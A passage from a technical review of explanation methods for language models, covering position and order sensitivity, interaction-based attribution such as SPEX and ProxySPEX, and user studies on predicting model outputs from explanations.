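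Models newer than RoBERTa still have the weakness that the bridge questions exposed. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) added paragraphs that lead through a believable chain of facts to a wrong answer. Older kinds of misleading text had proved too weak to test large language models properly, but every model in the study, including GPT-4 (2023), performed worse with these paragraphs. The edits would suit a newer version of the test, but the study measured only the models' answers, so it doesn't show whether an attribution would have predicted the failures.

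## Changes of order and position

Ye and colleagues also shuffled the paragraphs that came with a question, leaving every word intact, and the model often gave a different answer. They suspected a learned bias, such as a preference for the first paragraph because the answer tends to occur there, and they judged that no current attribution method could indicate it. They based this judgment on what attribution scores can contain rather than on a measured failure, since they gave no figures for how often the answer changed and made no forecasts for this edit.

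Shuffling keeps all the tokens but changes their positions, and a list of token scores has an entry for "documentary" but none for its position. The altered inputs used to compute the scores don't test the effect of position either, because occlusion, LIME and SHAP remove tokens or fill gaps, and Integrated Gradients shrinks embeddings, all without reordering the text. (The "orders" in the definition of the Shapley value are orders of revealing the tokens, not orders of the text.) As with replaced words, two models can therefore get identical scores even if shuffling the paragraphs changes only one model's answer.

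*OrdShap* (Hill, Hill and colleagues, 2025) uses a small game to show that Shapley values can miss a large effect of order. A player draws items from a pile. A hat is worth 3 points if it comes after a bag and nothing otherwise, the bag is worth nothing, and gloves count only in pairs. The sequence "hat, hat, hat, bag, right glove, right glove" is worth 0. Removing any combination of items leaves the total at 0, so every Shapley value is 0. Moving the bag to the front raises the total to 9.

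Scores for pairs of tokens also don't show whether a link is strong because of what the tokens are or because of where they are in the input. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) points out that methods that trace importance through a model's layers mix a token's position with its content.

### How much order matters in current models

The gap would have little practical importance if current models ignored order. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, measured position effects in models with 1.7 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters. One task used MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They placed the correct option at A for every question, then at B, C and D. In the other task, a model read 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and that document stood first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth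 or last. With $e_k$ for the percentage of correct answers when the correct option or document is in position $k$, the position gap is

$$\Delta = \max_k e_k - \min_k e_k$$

The table gives the gap in percentage points for English, without the models' extended thinking modes.

| Model | Multiple choice, direct answer | Multiple choice, step-by-step prompt | 20 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
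| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models and step-by-step reasoning reduce position bias. But when models answer directly, size does not always help, since Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V4 have larger gaps than Qwen3-8B. The prompt and the language can also change the gap a lot. Adding five worked examples without reasoning raised the gap for Qwen3-1.7B to 56.9 points. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese and 3.6 in English.

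The document gaps for the larger models are small enough that they could be partly due to chance. Each gap compares the best of five positions with the worst on 500 questions, so random variation alone would produce a gap above zero. If two positions give different results on 10% of the questions, the standard error of their difference is $\sqrt{0.10/500}$, or 1.4 points, so a gap of 2 points would not be unusual. However, most models showed a consistent pattern of better results when the document was near the beginning or the end.

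DeepSeek's thinking modes, which write out long reasoning before answering, had nearly uniform accuracy across positions. Li and colleagues call such models almost immune to position bias. Shorter reasoning doesn't always reduce the bias. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), a step-by-step prompt increased the estimated position bias of three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters and reversed its direction in a fourth.

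A model can be equally accurate at every option position and still change many of its answers when the options move. If moving the correct option from A to B turns 100 right answers wrong and 100 wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, measured both accuracy by position and answer changes on 1,140 MMLU questions. They rotated the options through all positions and counted a flip whenever the model did not choose the same content every time. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy had a standard deviation across positions of only 0.42 points, yet the model flipped on 22.5% of the questions. When Llama 3.1 8B reasoned before answering, its standard deviation fell from 5.56 to 0.81 points, but its flip rate barely changed, from 54.7% to 53.3%. A token attribution explains one answer at a time, so its reader needs to know about flips, which Li and colleagues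 did not measure.

*Same Evidence, Different Answer* (June 2026) is the closest modern counterpart to the 2021 work on shuffled paragraphs. Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli gave 18 models the same passages in six different orders, with questions from HotpotQA, MuSiQue (which, like HotpotQA, has questions that need several facts) and a medical dataset. The answer changed at least once on 13% of questions for Gemini-Pro 3.1, 23% for ChatGPT 5.5 and 24% for Claude Opus 4.7. The average for all 18 models was 41%.

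Some of those changes have nothing to do with order, because a model can give different answers to the same input. Paruchuri and colleagues checked this for two Gemini models by running one order six times. On the medical questions, Gemini-Pro 3.1's answers varied on 11% of questions when the order was fixed and on 20% across six different orders. For Gemini-Flash 3, the figures were 15% and 21%. Order made a difference on these questions, but randomness could account for more than half of the raw flip rate.

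Models also differ in which position they favour. *Position of Uncertainty* (Menschikov, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2025) found that Qwen2.5-7B used relevant text best when it came late in the prompt, although earlier work had suggested that transformers inherently favour early text. A reader therefore can't correct a heat map for position by assuming that the first paragraph always has more influence.

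### Giving position a share of the relevance

Layer-wise relevance propagation can assign relevance to position if it treats position as part of the input. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) does this for AttnLRP, the variant that splits relevance equally when a transformer multiplies two quantities. Transformers need position encodings unless something else in the network marks token order, because attention on its own treats tokens as an unordered set. Models such as BERT add a position vector to each token's embedding before the first layer. Most recent open models instead use rotary encodings, which act inside every attention layer.

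Earlier versions of LRP send relevance back to the token embeddings $E_1, \dots, E_L$ alone. Bakish and colleagues replace each embedding with a pair,

$$\bigl(E_i,\ (P_{i,1}, \dots, P_{i,K})\bigr)$$

where $P_{i,k}$ is the position information that token $i$ receives in layer $k$ of a model with $K$ layers. If the model adds position vectors only at the start, there is a single $P_i$. The first layer then receives the sum $z_i = E_i + P_i$, and the relevance $R(z_i)$ divides in proportion to what each part contributed:

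$$R(P_i) = P_i\,\frac{R(z_i)}{E_i + P_i + \varepsilon}, \qquad R(E_i) = E_i\,\frac{R(z_i)}{E_i + P_i + \varepsilon}$$

The division applies to each entry of the vectors separately. A made-up token with two entries shows the arithmetic, without the tiny stabilising term $\varepsilon$.

| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token vector $E$ | 0.6 | −0.2 | |
| Position vector $P$ | 0.2 | 0.5 | |
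| Sum $z$ | 0.8 | 0.3 | |
| Relevance arriving at $z$ | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Relevance of the position | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Relevance of the token | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 |

A method that keeps only the last row gives 0.1 and loses the other 0.6. The rule becomes unstable where the two vectors nearly cancel. For example, entries of 0.50 and −0.49 would receive 50 and −49 times the incoming relevance.

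Rotary encodings require a different rule because they multiply instead of adding. In each attention layer, a token has a query vector $q_i$, which helps determine how much it takes from other tokens, and a key vector $k_i$, which helps determine how much others take from it. The model turns both by an angle that grows with the token's position. With $\Theta_i$ for this rotation,

$$\tilde q_i = \Theta_i q_i, \qquad \tilde k_i = \Theta_i k_i$$

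The match between a rotated query and a rotated key then depends on the distance between the two tokens as well as on their content. Bakish and colleagues apply AttnLRP's equal split to these products, so the rotation receives half of the relevance that arrives at each:

$$R(\Theta_i) = \tfrac12 R(\tilde q_i) + \tfrac12 R(\tilde k_i)$$

This share is always one half, regardless of the rotation. Even a rotation by zero degrees, which leaves the vector unchanged, would receive half of the relevance. In a model that compared tokens only by content, position would also receive half of the relevance at the queries and keys. For rotary models, a high position score may therefore mean only that attention to or from the token mattered.

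Bakish and colleagues also derive a rule for ALiBi, an encoding that adjusts attention according to the distance between two tokens. The rule assigns relevance to each position in proportion to its number, so the result depends on more than the distance. The later position receives 5/2 times the relevance of the distance term when the tokens are at positions 5 and 3, and 105/2 times when they are at positions 105 and 103, although ALiBi makes the same adjustment in both cases.

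The last step combines everything into one score per token:

$$\text{score}_i = \sum_d \max\bigl(0,\, R(E_i)_d\bigr) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_d \max\bigl(0,\, R(P_{i,k})_d\bigr)$$

Keeping a separate record for each layer prevents negative relevance in one layer from cancelling positive relevance in another. In a masking test on film reviews, the error rose from 6.52 to 7.12 without separate records. The sum also undoes part of the original purpose, since readers again see one number per token and can't tell how much of it comes from position unless they look at the position part separately.

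### What the lemmas establish

Three lemmas support the method. The first is that LRP violates conservation (the requirement that total relevance stay constant from layer to layer) if the model adds position vectors and the explanation ignores their share of the relevance. That share is the missing 0.6 in the example. In three sizes of DeiT, an image transformer, position received between 9% and 22% of the total relevance. The second lemma is that the new rules for encodings inside attention layers conserve relevance.

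Both results concern the shares before the final sum, which drops negative values. In the worked example, the positive shares are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5, so the token's score is 0.9 although only 0.7 arrived. Conservation also constrains only the total, so it doesn't imply that either part predicts how the model would respond to a change.

The third lemma is meant to show that ordinary LRP fails on a task that depends only on position. The model has one attention layer with ALiBi and takes two tokens as input. All the weights applied to the tokens are zero, and each token contributes the same constant $b$ to the output. Ordinary LRP gives both tokens a score of zero, because no relevance passes back through zero weights and the rules ignore constants. Bakish and colleagues call this explanation unfaithful because position determined the attention weights. Their own rules give position some relevance.

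Swapping the two tokens in this model leaves the output at $b$, because the output doesn't depend on what either token is. The scores of zero are therefore correct as a measure of the effect of reordering, and a positive position score is misleading. The calculation also leaves out softmax, the step that makes a token's attention weights add up to 1. With softmax, the output would be $b$ whatever the distances, so position would have no effect.

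### Gains over AttnLRP

The text experiments mask a growing share of the tokens in order of their scores. The table shows one of the measures, an accumulated squared error (lower is better), from the version of the test that Bakish and colleagues call "generation". They fine-tuned the first three models on film reviews and did not fine-tune the fourth.

| Model and task | AttnLRP | Position part only | Full method |
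|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B, film reviews | 7.63 | 6.79 | 6.52 |
| LLaMA-2 7B compressed, film reviews | 11.35 | 10.73 | 10.14 |
| Tiny-LLaMA, film reviews | 8.07 | 3.92 | 4.92 |
| LLaMA-3 8B, multiple choice | 66.40 | 61.01 | 61.29 |
| LLaMA-3 8B, next-token prediction | 41.70 | 40.54 | 40.47 |

The full method reduced the error in every row, by 3% to 39%. The 51% reduction that Bakish and colleagues report for Tiny-LLaMA is for the position part alone. In a second version of the test, their method's error for Tiny-LLaMA was slightly higher than AttnLRP's, at 4.08 against 4.03, although they write that it did better on all measures. On the other measure, where higher is better, the gains were smaller, for example from 0.779 to 0.796 for LLaMA-2 7B.

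For images, they compared the highlighted areas with human outlines of the objects. The overlap improved by 1.3 to 3.1 points, depending on model size. Maps of position relevance tended to cover a whole bird or snake, while AttnLRP highlighted a few patches. These maps look more sensible, but overlap with a human outline measures an explanation's plausibility more than its faithfulness to the model.

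The position part does surprisingly well by itself, and Bakish and colleagues take this as evidence that it carries an important signal of its own. A masking test can't show that the signal concerns order, because the remaining tokens stay in place. The equal split for rotary encodings suggests another explanation, that the position part largely measures how much the attention to and from a token mattered. Film reviews are also poorly suited to testing for order effects. When Hill and colleagues rearranged whole sentences in them, DistilBERT's predictions hardly changed.

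The method also inherits the weaknesses of AttnLRP. You et al. compared AttnLRP's scores with the effect of leaving out one token at a time and found correlations of only 0.22 on short film-review sentences and 0.25 on long reviews.

### Position scores and actual reordering

Nobody appears to have tested whether position-aware relevance predicts what happens when the text is reordered, and there are reasons to doubt that it would. The share of 0.6 in the worked example measures the contribution of having the position vector rather than not having it. But a token that moves gets a different position vector, and the effect depends on the difference between the old vector and the new one. The earlier distinction between removing a word and replacing it therefore applies to positions too. Swapping two paragraphs also moves hundreds of tokens at once, and their separate scores need not add up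 to the effect of the swap.

Hill and colleagues tested position scores by moving features. Their method, OrdShap, runs a model on many shuffled and partly masked versions of a sequence. For each feature $i$ and position $\ell$, it estimates $\gamma_{i,\ell}$, the feature's average contribution at that position. The mean over all positions is the feature's value score, and the slope of a line fitted through the $\gamma_{i,\ell}$ is its position score. A positive slope means the output rises as the feature moves later. In the game with the bag, the bag gets a negative slope because fewer items can follow it when it comes late.

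The researchers applied the method to models that read intensive-care records and predicted either death or a stay of at least three days, and to DistilBERT on film reviews. For 200 examples per model, they moved features with negative position scores to the front and those with positive scores to the end, then measured the probability of the original prediction. This probability generally rose for the medical models and stayed about the same for the reviews. Moving features according to the scores of LIME, SHAP and other standard methods had no effect in one medical task and lowered the probability in the other tests.

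This is direct evidence that a position score can indicate the effect of a move, but it comes from small classifiers, and the scores are computed from runs on reordered inputs. OrdShap therefore summarises the effects of many reorderings instead of predicting them from the original text. The comparison also uses the standard scores for a purpose they weren't designed for, since a positive LIME score was never meant to indicate that a token should be moved later.

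A single slope can hide a dip in the middle, which is the pattern Li and colleagues found with 20 documents. If a document contributes 1.0 at the start, 0.5 a quarter of the way through, 0 in the middle, 0.5 at three quarters and 1.0 at the end, the fitted slope is zero. Only the full table of $\gamma_{i,\ell}$ would show the dip.

How much a move changes the meaning of an input also depends on the kind of data. If a glucose test is moved later in a hospital record, the record describes a different course of illness, and a good model may well change its prediction. The order of two retrieved encyclopedia articles usually doesn't affect their meaning, so if swapping them changes the model's answer, that is more clearly a fault.

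### Running the other orders

The obvious alternative is to reorder the text and run the model again. If a system reads only two paragraphs, there is only one other order, so one extra run is enough to test it. *RAGE Against the Machine* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that does this for longer lists of documents. It starts with the orders that keep the most pairs of documents in their original relative order, and stops when the answer changes or it reaches a limit. When a new order changes the answer, that small, realistic change serves as the explanation.

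In one of their examples, a user asks Llama 2 7B which of three tennis players is best and supplies several documents that rank them by different criteria. The model answers "Roger Federer", and removing documents in various combinations shows that this answer comes from the first document, which ranks players by match wins. Moving that document to the second position changes the answer to "Novak Djokovic". A score for the document could have identified it as the source of the original answer, but would not have shown that its influence depended on coming first.

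Trying every order soon becomes impossible, since ten documents have more than 3.6 million orders. Random sampling still works if enough of them change the answer. If a share $p$ does, the chance that $n$ random orders reveal at least one change is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p = 20\%$, ten runs have an 89% chance of showing at least one change. With $p = 5\%$, that chance is only 40%, and raising it to 95% takes 59 runs. Some runs should repeat the original order, as in the Gemini control, so that random variation isn't mistaken for an order effect.

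On text tasks, Paruchuri and colleagues found that comparing just two runs detected 47% to 80% of the cases found with six orders. In tests with Gemini models, withholding an answer whenever two runs disagreed raised accuracy on the remaining 80% of questions from 62.9% to 64.8%. A majority vote over three runs reached the same accuracy without withholding answers, and six runs did slightly worse. Accuracy would have been 67.4% with the best order for every question and 58.0% with the worst.

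These runs show that order matters but not why. Ye and colleagues blamed position encodings, but a paragraph that begins with "he" may also be harder to understand when it comes before the paragraph that names him. In most current language models, order also matters because each token can draw only on the tokens before it. Menschikov and colleagues cite theoretical work that traces a preference for early text to this restriction. Position-aware relevance gives credit only to the encodings, so it doesn't measure effects of the restriction itself. It takes little more computation than one backward pass through the model, regardless of the number of documents. It would be useful for choosing which documents to move first if someone showed that its scores identify the documents whose position matters.

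## Joint effects of several input parts in large models

A position score, like an ordinary attribution score, belongs to one token or document, but many answers depend on several parts of the input together. In one test prompt from *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026), the model must decide whether a recipe containing "honey butter" is suitable for a vegan guest. The correct answer is "no", but changing either "vegan" to "vegetarian" or "honey butter" to "maple syrup" would make it "yes". Comparing the genres of two films also depends on two parts of the input together, as does answering a question from two documents that each contain half of the evidence.

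An explanation can record this dependence by scoring combinations of parts. For two parts, the usual score is the interaction coefficient, which is their joint effect minus the sum of their separate effects. Archipelago squares this coefficient, but the unsquared value distinguishes the AND model of the two films, where it is 1, from the OR model, where it is −1. For the film-matching model, which answers "yes" if both descriptions contain "documentary" or neither does, the coefficient is 2, even though each word has a Shapley value of zero.

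Joint effects are hard to compute because there are so many combinations of input parts. A text with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs, about 75 million combinations of five parts, and $2^{100}$ (roughly $10^{30}$) subsets. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* that computing interaction scores exactly requires the model's output on every subset.

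### How SPEX finds the important combinations

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation by assuming that only a few combinations of input parts matter. The parts can be words, sentences or whole documents. Let $f(S)$ be the model's output when only the parts in $S$ remain and a placeholder token replaces the others. For a classifier, $f$ is the raw score of one class. For a model that writes its answer, $f$ measures how likely the model is to produce its original answer, so it doesn't show what the model would answer instead.

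Any function of parts that are either present or masked has an exact Fourier expansion:

$$f(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\,F(T)$$

Each coefficient $F(T)$ belongs to one combination $T$. Its term is added if $S$ contains an even number of the parts in $T$ and subtracted if $S$ contains an odd number. The coefficients for the three film models are:

| Coefficient | AND | OR | Matching |
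|---|---|---|---|
| No words (the average output) | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| First word | −1/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| Second word | −1/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| Both words | 1/4 | −1/4 | 1/2 |

Multiplying the last row by 4 gives the interaction coefficients.

The expansion still has $2^n$ coefficients. Kang and colleagues assume that nearly all of them are close to zero and that the large ones involve few parts. They find the large ones as follows:

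1. They choose 256 masks by a random rule and run the model on each. A transform of the outputs sorts all $2^n$ coefficients into 256 bins and gives the sum in each bin. Because few coefficients are large, many bins contain only one large coefficient.
2. To identify the combination it belongs to, they flip a chosen set of parts in every mask, hiding those that were present and restoring those that were hidden, and run the model again. The sum in the bin changes sign if the combination contains an odd number of the flipped parts.
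3. They repeat this with other sets of parts, taken from a BCH code, a type of code that corrects errors in digital communication. The pattern of sign changes then identifies the combination even if smaller coefficients in the bin have corrupted some of the signs.
4. They subtract each coefficient they find from the other bins it falls into. This can leave another bin with only one large coefficient, so they search again.

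If the important combination is sentences 3 and 7, flipping sentence 3 alone changes the sign, but flipping both does not. Flipping one part at a time would take 1,000 repetitions for a text with 1,000 parts, while the code needs about 50 repetitions. The basic decoder succeeds if the parts in the combination and the wrong signs total at most five. With three random rules, the whole procedure takes about 16,000 runs of the model for the shortest texts and 43,000 for texts of 1,000 to 2,000 parts.

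### Reconstructing outputs on masked texts

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three datasets. DistilBERT classified 160 film reviews of up to 2,047 words. Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, answered 100 questions from HotpotQA, with sentences as the parts, and 100 from DROP, with words as the parts. DROP questions require operations such as adding or sorting facts from a passage. For each text, the researchers compared the reconstructed output $\hat f$ with the real one on 10,000 random masks:

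$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_S \bigl(\hat f(S) - f(S)\bigr)^2}{\sum_S \bigl(f(S) - \bar f\bigr)^2}$$

A score of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and a score below 0 means they are worse than always predicting the average output $\bar f$. The last column of the table gives the best score among three older methods for scoring combinations (Faith-Banzhaf, Faith-Shap and Shapley-Taylor). These methods must enumerate all combinations up to a chosen size, so they become too slow for long texts.

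| Dataset and length | SPEX | LIME | SHAP | Best older combination method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Reviews, 64–127 words | 0.87 | 0.66 | −1.17 | |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 | |
| DROP, 128–255 words | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.14 | |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.43 | −5.29 | |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | −1.09 | 0.84 |
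| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 | |

Kang and colleagues report that their method gains up to 20% over single-part methods on long inputs. On texts too long for the older combination methods, it beat the best single-part method by 0.04 to 0.24. SHAP's very low scores are unsurprising because its attributions only have to add up correctly for the complete text.

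The largest gap in the table is for short HotpotQA texts, where LIME reached only 0.38. This is good evidence that the answers depended on combinations of sentences, but weaker evidence for the search procedure, because SPEX's budget for a text of 14 sentences is 21,504 runs, more than the 16,384 subsets such a text has. The procedure is more useful for long texts, where it described reviews of more than 1,000 words with an average of 82 coefficients.

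HotpotQA also labels the sentences that people consider necessary for each answer. The researchers calculated the average share of labelled sentences in the ten highest-scoring combinations. SPEX did better than Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shap whatever the number of runs. In one text of 128 sentences, the top combination of three consisted of exactly the three labelled sentences. But a combination of only two of those sentences would also score 100%, so the measure can't show that the model used all the evidence. It is also based on agreement with people, so it tests plausibility more than faithfulness.

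### Successors that need fewer runs

Most of the SPEX researchers also worked on *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a version that needs less computation. They noticed that important combinations tend to be hierarchical, meaning that if three parts matter jointly, the pairs among them usually matter too. In samples from two tasks, removing one part from an important combination left another important combination more than 80% of the time.

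Decision trees are good at learning such patterns, so Butler and colleagues run the model on random masks, fit an ensemble of trees to the outputs and convert the trees into Fourier coefficients. About 200 coefficients were enough. They use 1,300 to 5,300 runs for a text of 100 parts, and report the same accuracy as SPEX with about a tenth of the runs. In tests that included Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters, the method reconstructed outputs 15% to 25% better than a regression with one coefficient per part.

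This tree-based approach may work poorly when a model compares two facts. In the film-matching model, the pair has a large coefficient but each word alone has a coefficient of zero. A first split on either word therefore doesn't improve a tree's predictions, so the fitting procedure doesn't favor it. Butler and colleagues found in simulations that their trees did worse when the important combinations were not hierarchical. Trained language models may rarely compare facts as cleanly as the film-matching model does, but a user who suspects a comparison should not rely on trees alone to find it.

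Thies and colleagues also fit trees, but they compute interaction scores from them faster and can correct the scores by estimating the trees' errors. Their method, ProxySHAP, had lower error than ProxySPEX and an older method across 54 datasets of text, images, tables and other data. Large combinations still require many runs, because the bound on the correction's variance grows with $n^{k-1}$ for combinations of $k$ out of $n$ parts. With 100 parts, moving from pairs to triples takes 100 times as many runs to keep the same bound. As a rule of thumb, they recommend the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 parts.

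All these methods rely on the assumption that most combinations of input parts are unimportant. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) supports this assumption for newer models, including Qwen3-8B, Phi-4 and Gemma-3-12B. In samples of 20 prompts per model-dataset pair, a few interactions were strong and most were negligible.

### Tokens, token pairs and phrase pairs

A combination of input parts that improves reconstruction may still make a poor explanation. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reprints a study in which Sun and colleagues compared single tokens, token pairs and phrase pairs. The simulatability results favoured phrase pairs. The study made 12 comparisons of the formats, using two models, three ways of computing scores and two tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (the SNLI dataset) and whether evidence supports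 a claim (FEVER).

To form phrase pairs, the researchers treated tokens as points in a network, with links weighted by the token pairs' scores. An algorithm grouped strongly linked tokens, and neighbouring tokens in a group became phrases. Because a phrase pair contains more words than a token pair, the deletion tests removed or kept the same number of distinct tokens for every format.

No format was best on every measure:

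- Removing single tokens changed the model's prediction most often in 7 of the 12 comparisons, and removing token pairs did so in the other 5.
- Keeping only phrase pairs preserved the prediction best in 7 comparisons, against 3 for single tokens.
- Phrase pairs generally agreed best with human annotations of which parts belong together.
- Importance was spread more evenly over token pairs than over single tokens or phrase pairs, which makes it harder to pick out the few pairs that matter.

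The thesis describes a trade-off between deletion scores and human agreement. Connecting words help phrases make sense to readers, but removing those words may have little effect on the model.

The advantage in human agreement also depended on how the scores were computed. For BERT on SNLI, phrase pairs built from attention weights had an average precision of 57.4%, compared with 33.8% for random phrase pairs and only 30.2% for phrase pairs built from a Shapley method. The benefit for simulatability depended on how the explanation was presented to a second model, which had to reproduce BERT's predictions. Phrase pairs helped most in five of six comparisons when symbols in the text marked the explanation, but in only two of six when the explanation came at the end of the text.

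In this comparison, a pair of tokens can score high without interacting. The Shapley method measures how much one token adds when the other is present, then averages the two directions. Suppose a film model answers "yes" whenever the first description contains "documentary" and ignores the second description. The two words then get a pair score of 1/4, although their interaction coefficient is zero. The comparison shows how the choice of format affects several measures, but it doesn't establish whether formats with pairs capture joint effects.

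### From masked texts to plausible edits

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, restate a theorem that $2^n$ interaction scores can exactly reproduce a model's output on all $2^n$ masked versions of a text with $n$ maskable parts. Because this holds for any model, a close match on masked texts can be weaker evidence than it sounds. The informative finding is how few scores are enough for a good approximation.

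The approximation also describes the model's behavior on texts very unlike the original. A random mask hides each part with a probability of one half, so for a review of 1,000 words, almost every test mask hides between 440 and 560 words. An $R^2$ of 0.7 on such masks is little evidence that the approximation is accurate when only one word is missing. Like other scores computed from masked texts, it is no evidence of accuracy when a word is replaced with another, such as "romance".

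Small changes to the text around the scored words can also change interaction scores. Qin and colleagues slightly altered the template of multiple-choice prompts, such as by writing "ANSWERS" for "Answers", and recomputed the interactions among the words of the question and its options. When the model's answer changed, about half of the strong interactions reversed sign, and only 2.7% to 6.8% kept their sign and approximate size. When the answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the strong interactions still reversed sign, more than doubled in strength, or lost more than half their strength.

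Part of this instability may come from the type of score. Qin and colleagues score a combination of $k$ words by adding and subtracting the outputs on $2^k$ masked texts, so small changes in many outputs can add up to a large change in the score. Consistent with this, they found that larger combinations were less stable. Kang and colleagues chose Fourier coefficients partly because these don't amplify noise in this way, but they didn't test whether their scores stay stable when the template changes.

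Supporters of these methods can reply that masking only has to suggest which realistic edit to try. A text of 128 sentences contains 341,376 combinations of three. If one combination scores far higher than the rest, a tester can change a fact in one of its three sentences and run the model again. The evidence then comes from the model's output on the edited text.

A puzzle from Kang and colleagues illustrates this use. A trolley is rolling away from five people, and the reader must judge whether "You should not pull the lever" is true. The story's last sentence says that pulling the lever may cause physical strain, which should make the correct answer, "true", easier to find. Llama 3.2 gave that answer in only 11.8% of 1,000 runs. SPEX gave many words in that sentence negative scores and found a notable interaction among "you", "haven't" and "yet". Deleting the whole sentence left a natural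 text and raised accuracy to 20.8%. This is one example, and the negative scores of single words already pointed to the same sentence.

Masking can also miss an edit that would change the model's answer. For the film model that answers "yes" unless it finds a genre mismatch, all interaction scores are zero, as the occlusion scores were, because no masked version contains a mismatch. A strong interaction is therefore a reason to try an edit, but edits can also matter where interactions are weak.

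A search with masks has to take less work than testing realistic edits directly. SPEX needs about 31,000 model runs for 128 sentences, while testing one realistic edit for each of the 8,128 sentence pairs would take about a quarter as many. ProxySPEX needs roughly 1,800 to 7,200, so it could save some runs. Writing thousands of sensible edits may take more work than running the model on them, which is a reason to search with masks first.

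Neither Kang and colleagues nor Butler and colleagues tested how often a strong interaction leads to an edit that changes the answer. But their mathematics only requires two versions of each part, and the second doesn't have to be a mask. In the question of whether Ulrich Walter and Léopold Eyharts were both from Germany, the two versions could be "German" and "French". If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the interaction coefficient over the four combinations is 1 for a model that checks both nationalities and 0 for a model that reads only about Eyharts. The yes-or-no label that Ye and colleagues used could not distinguish these two models, but they had already made the four runs needed to compute the coefficient.

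## Studies in which people or language models predict the output from an explanation

Ye and colleagues used a fixed rule to turn attribution scores into forecasts. Someone who reads a heat map or a written explanation has no such rule and has to infer what the explanation implies. To measure how well readers do this, researchers show the explanation to a person or a language model, here called the predictor, and ask how the explained model will answer a changed input.

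### Predicting twice

A predictor can often be right without any explanation, because many changes leave the answer as it was and because the predictor may know what a sensible model would say. The experiments therefore have two phases. In the first, the predictor $P$ sees the original input $x$, the model's answer $y$ and the changed input $\tilde{x}$. In the second, it also sees the explanation $e$:

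$$\hat y_1 = P(x, y, \tilde x), \qquad \hat y_2 = P(x, y, e, \tilde x)$$

The researchers then run the model on $\tilde{x}$ to get its real answer. The gain is the percentage of correct predictions in the second phase minus the percentage in the first.

In the film example, the model still outputs "yes" when one documentary becomes a romance, but most predictors without an explanation would guess that the answer changes to "no". A heat map that highlights "documentary" twice would make them more confident in that wrong guess, so the gain would be zero.

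How much an explanation improves predictions depends on the predictor as well as the explanation. A predictor that is already accurate without the explanation has little room to improve, and one that misunderstands the explanation may do worse with it.

### People as predictors

In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Hase and Bansal ran a two-phase study with people, using text and tabular data. They found that explanations clearly helped in only a few cases, including LIME on tabular data.

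More evidence exists for images. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps, which highlight the image regions that influenced a classifier. Of the 47 studies that included a condition without maps, 55% reported some benefit, 70% some null result and 30% some harm (one study could report all three). None of the studies in which people had to predict the classifier's output found a consistent benefit.

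One of the reviewed publications reports three experiments in which people did this task. The maps helped when the classifier relied on a misleading cue and when it correctly told apart two similar kinds of leaf. They did not help when it kept confusing two similar species of fox. Müller suspects that the maps looked nearly the same for right and wrong predictions. A map shows where the relevant features are but not what the classifier does with them, and a highlight on the word "documentary" has the same limitation. The analogy with text is limited, though, because people can see at a glance what is in a highlighted image region, while a word's effect may depend on a sentence elsewhere.

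A more recent experiment with people used self-explanations, in which a model states in words what led to its answer. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, started from yes/no questions that require some unstated background knowledge. Three language models wrote follow-up questions, and the researchers also made four kinds of controlled change, which they call pragmatic perturbations:

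- They changed an assumption. One question asks whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace bowling pins, and the follow-up supposes that someone first gave them the size, shape and weight of pins.
- They replaced a key word with a related one, such as "car" with "sports car" in a question about whether a cheetah could outrun it.
- They made a quantity stronger or weaker, such as "some birds" for "all birds".
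- They added background facts to the question.

The 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers, first without its explanation and then with it. They had to choose "yes" or "no" even when they had no idea. Each row of the table covers 100 questions.

| Follow-up question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
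| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Changed assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Related word | 76% | 80% |
| Changed quantity | 82% | 84% |
| Added facts | 76% | 82% |

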